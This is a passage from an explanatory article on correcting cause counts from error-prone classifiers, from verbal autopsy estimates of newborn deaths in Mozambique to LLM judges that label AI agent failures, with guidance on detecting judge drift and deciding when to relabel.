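Public health researchers have worked on the same problem for years. Where many people die outside hospitals, interviewers ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms, and a computer program infers the cause of death. Health agencies then count the deaths from each inferred cause to set priorities. Abhirup Datta, Jacob Fiksel and colleagues developed a way to correct these counts with misclassification matrices, the field's name for confusion matrices.

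Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, applied the method to newborns in Mozambique. They estimated the error rates of three programs from 1,379 deaths at surveillance sites, mostly in seven African and Asian countries, where experts had determined the cause from tissue samples, laboratory tests and medical records. They then corrected the totals for 1,192 deaths in Mozambique for which only interviews existed. Combining the three programs gave these results:

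| Cause | Uncorrected | Corrected | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, meningitis and other infections | 26% | 58% | 47–68% |
| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6–22% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6–18% |

The correction raised infections from the second most common cause to well over half of the deaths. Across all countries, the programs had recognised only 12% to 22% of infection deaths and attributed 31% to 44% of them to prematurity. A program that is usually wrong about a cause can therefore still be used to estimate the total for that cause, provided the program's mistakes follow a stable pattern that differs from cause to cause.

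One program missed infections because it checks causes in a fixed order. Of 61 infection deaths, 37 met its criteria for sepsis, but it labelled only two as sepsis because the other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on its list. A shop that always records the earliest error as the primary cause would also undercount unread pages whenever an outdated policy came first. *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Gilbert, Fiksel and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of this undercounting by splitting each death equally between its underlying and immediate causes. The refund run could likewise count as half a failure for each of its two errors.

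The 58% can't be checked directly because nobody has reference diagnoses for the 1,192 deaths. It depends on the programs making the same mistakes in those interviews as at the surveillance sites. That isn't guaranteed, since one program recognised 6% of infection deaths in South Africa and 31% in Kenya. Pramanik and colleagues therefore estimated separate rates for each country, relying more on the pooled data where a country had few deaths.

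*From Narratives to Numbers* (Fan, Visokay et al., 2024) used language models to classify causes of death from relatives' accounts, and prediction-powered inference to correct the resulting estimates. GPT-4 chose the right cause, out of five broad categories, for 75% of deaths in one Indian state. Correcting its predictions with expert labels for 20% of the deaths brought estimates of how causes varied with age close to those from a full set of labels. A simpler classifier was right for 63% of deaths, yet its uncorrected estimates were about as close to the truth as GPT-4's, so accuracy on individual deaths was a poor guide to the error in the estimated age pattern.

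### When corrections fail

The confusion-matrix correction assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed since the experts labelled their runs, but it allows the mix of causes to change. Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the error rates, but the labelled runs must be a random sample of the failures the team is counting. The planning example shows what happens when a team reuses old labels:

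| Situation | True share | Judge reports | Confusion-matrix correction | Prediction-powered inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has changed | 30% | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Planning errors are more common | 50% | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| The judge mislabels 45% of tool errors | 30% | 58.5% | 47.5% | 40.5% |

A fresh random sample would fix prediction-powered inference in every row.

A judge's error rates can change even if the judge doesn't, because a new agent fails in different ways. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful web-agent runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. In the paper's own partly simulated test with four agents, a correction that used the same error rates for every agent had an average error of up to 24.5 points and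 never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Using human labels for a random sample of each agent's own runs kept the average error below 0.3 points.

The same problem occurs in real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between the two rates in the correction formula was only 0.09, compared with 0.60 in the planning example. Fiedler recommends reporting this gap for each model and making weaker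 claims when it is small.

The way a team collects labels can also make them non-random. If experts read only the diagnoses that the judge was unsure about, their labels will probably overstate its error rate. Ameur and colleagues show that unequal sampling is fine as long as every failure has a known chance of selection. For example, if experts read half of the low-confidence diagnoses and a tenth of the rest, each label in the first group counts twice and each in the second counts ten times.

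Even a valid correction estimates only what the experts would have counted. When Shi and colleagues combined the labels from their two panels, they counted a cause if either panel had found it. Totals corrected to match those labels would be higher than totals based only on causes that both panels found.

### When to relabel

A change in the counts of causes can mean that the agent now fails differently or that the judge now labels differently. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge keeps rescoring. Because the items are fixed, only a change in the judge can move its scores on them. The paper's statistical test limits false alarms no matter how often a team checks the results, and it detected a switch to a different model version in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new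 item, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

An anchor set can't show that a new agent's failures are harder to diagnose. If they are, the judge may agree with humans less often. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement "judge drift" and points out that it can happen while the judge stays the same. Detecting it requires fresh labels. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people relabel about 300 items every week. As Jarmak advises, such a sample should also include cases that raised no alarm.

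How much change matters depends on the decision. In the planning example, each extra point in the share of tool errors mislabelled as planning adds about 1.2 points to the corrected total (0.7 × 1 / 0.6). If a 10-point error in that total would change the team's priorities, the team can tolerate a rise of about 9 points in the mislabelled share. Measuring that share to within 9 points takes about 140 random labels, so a team that labels 50 failures a month would need roughly three months to notice a change of that size.

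A workable rule is therefore to relabel after known changes without waiting for the monthly sample:

| What changed | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | Run the new judge on the existing labelled failures and recalculate its error rates |
| The agent's model or tools, the kind of task, or the log format | Have experts label a new random sample |
| The definitions of the causes | Relabel the existing sample under the new definitions, and rerun the judge with them |
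| Nothing known | Label a small random sample every month, and replace the old error rates once the combined samples show a change large enough to matter |

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the team should also run the judge on its anchor set regularly. Until the team has new labels, it should report the judge's total as "the judge labelled 48% of failures as planning errors", because the true share could be far from 48%.
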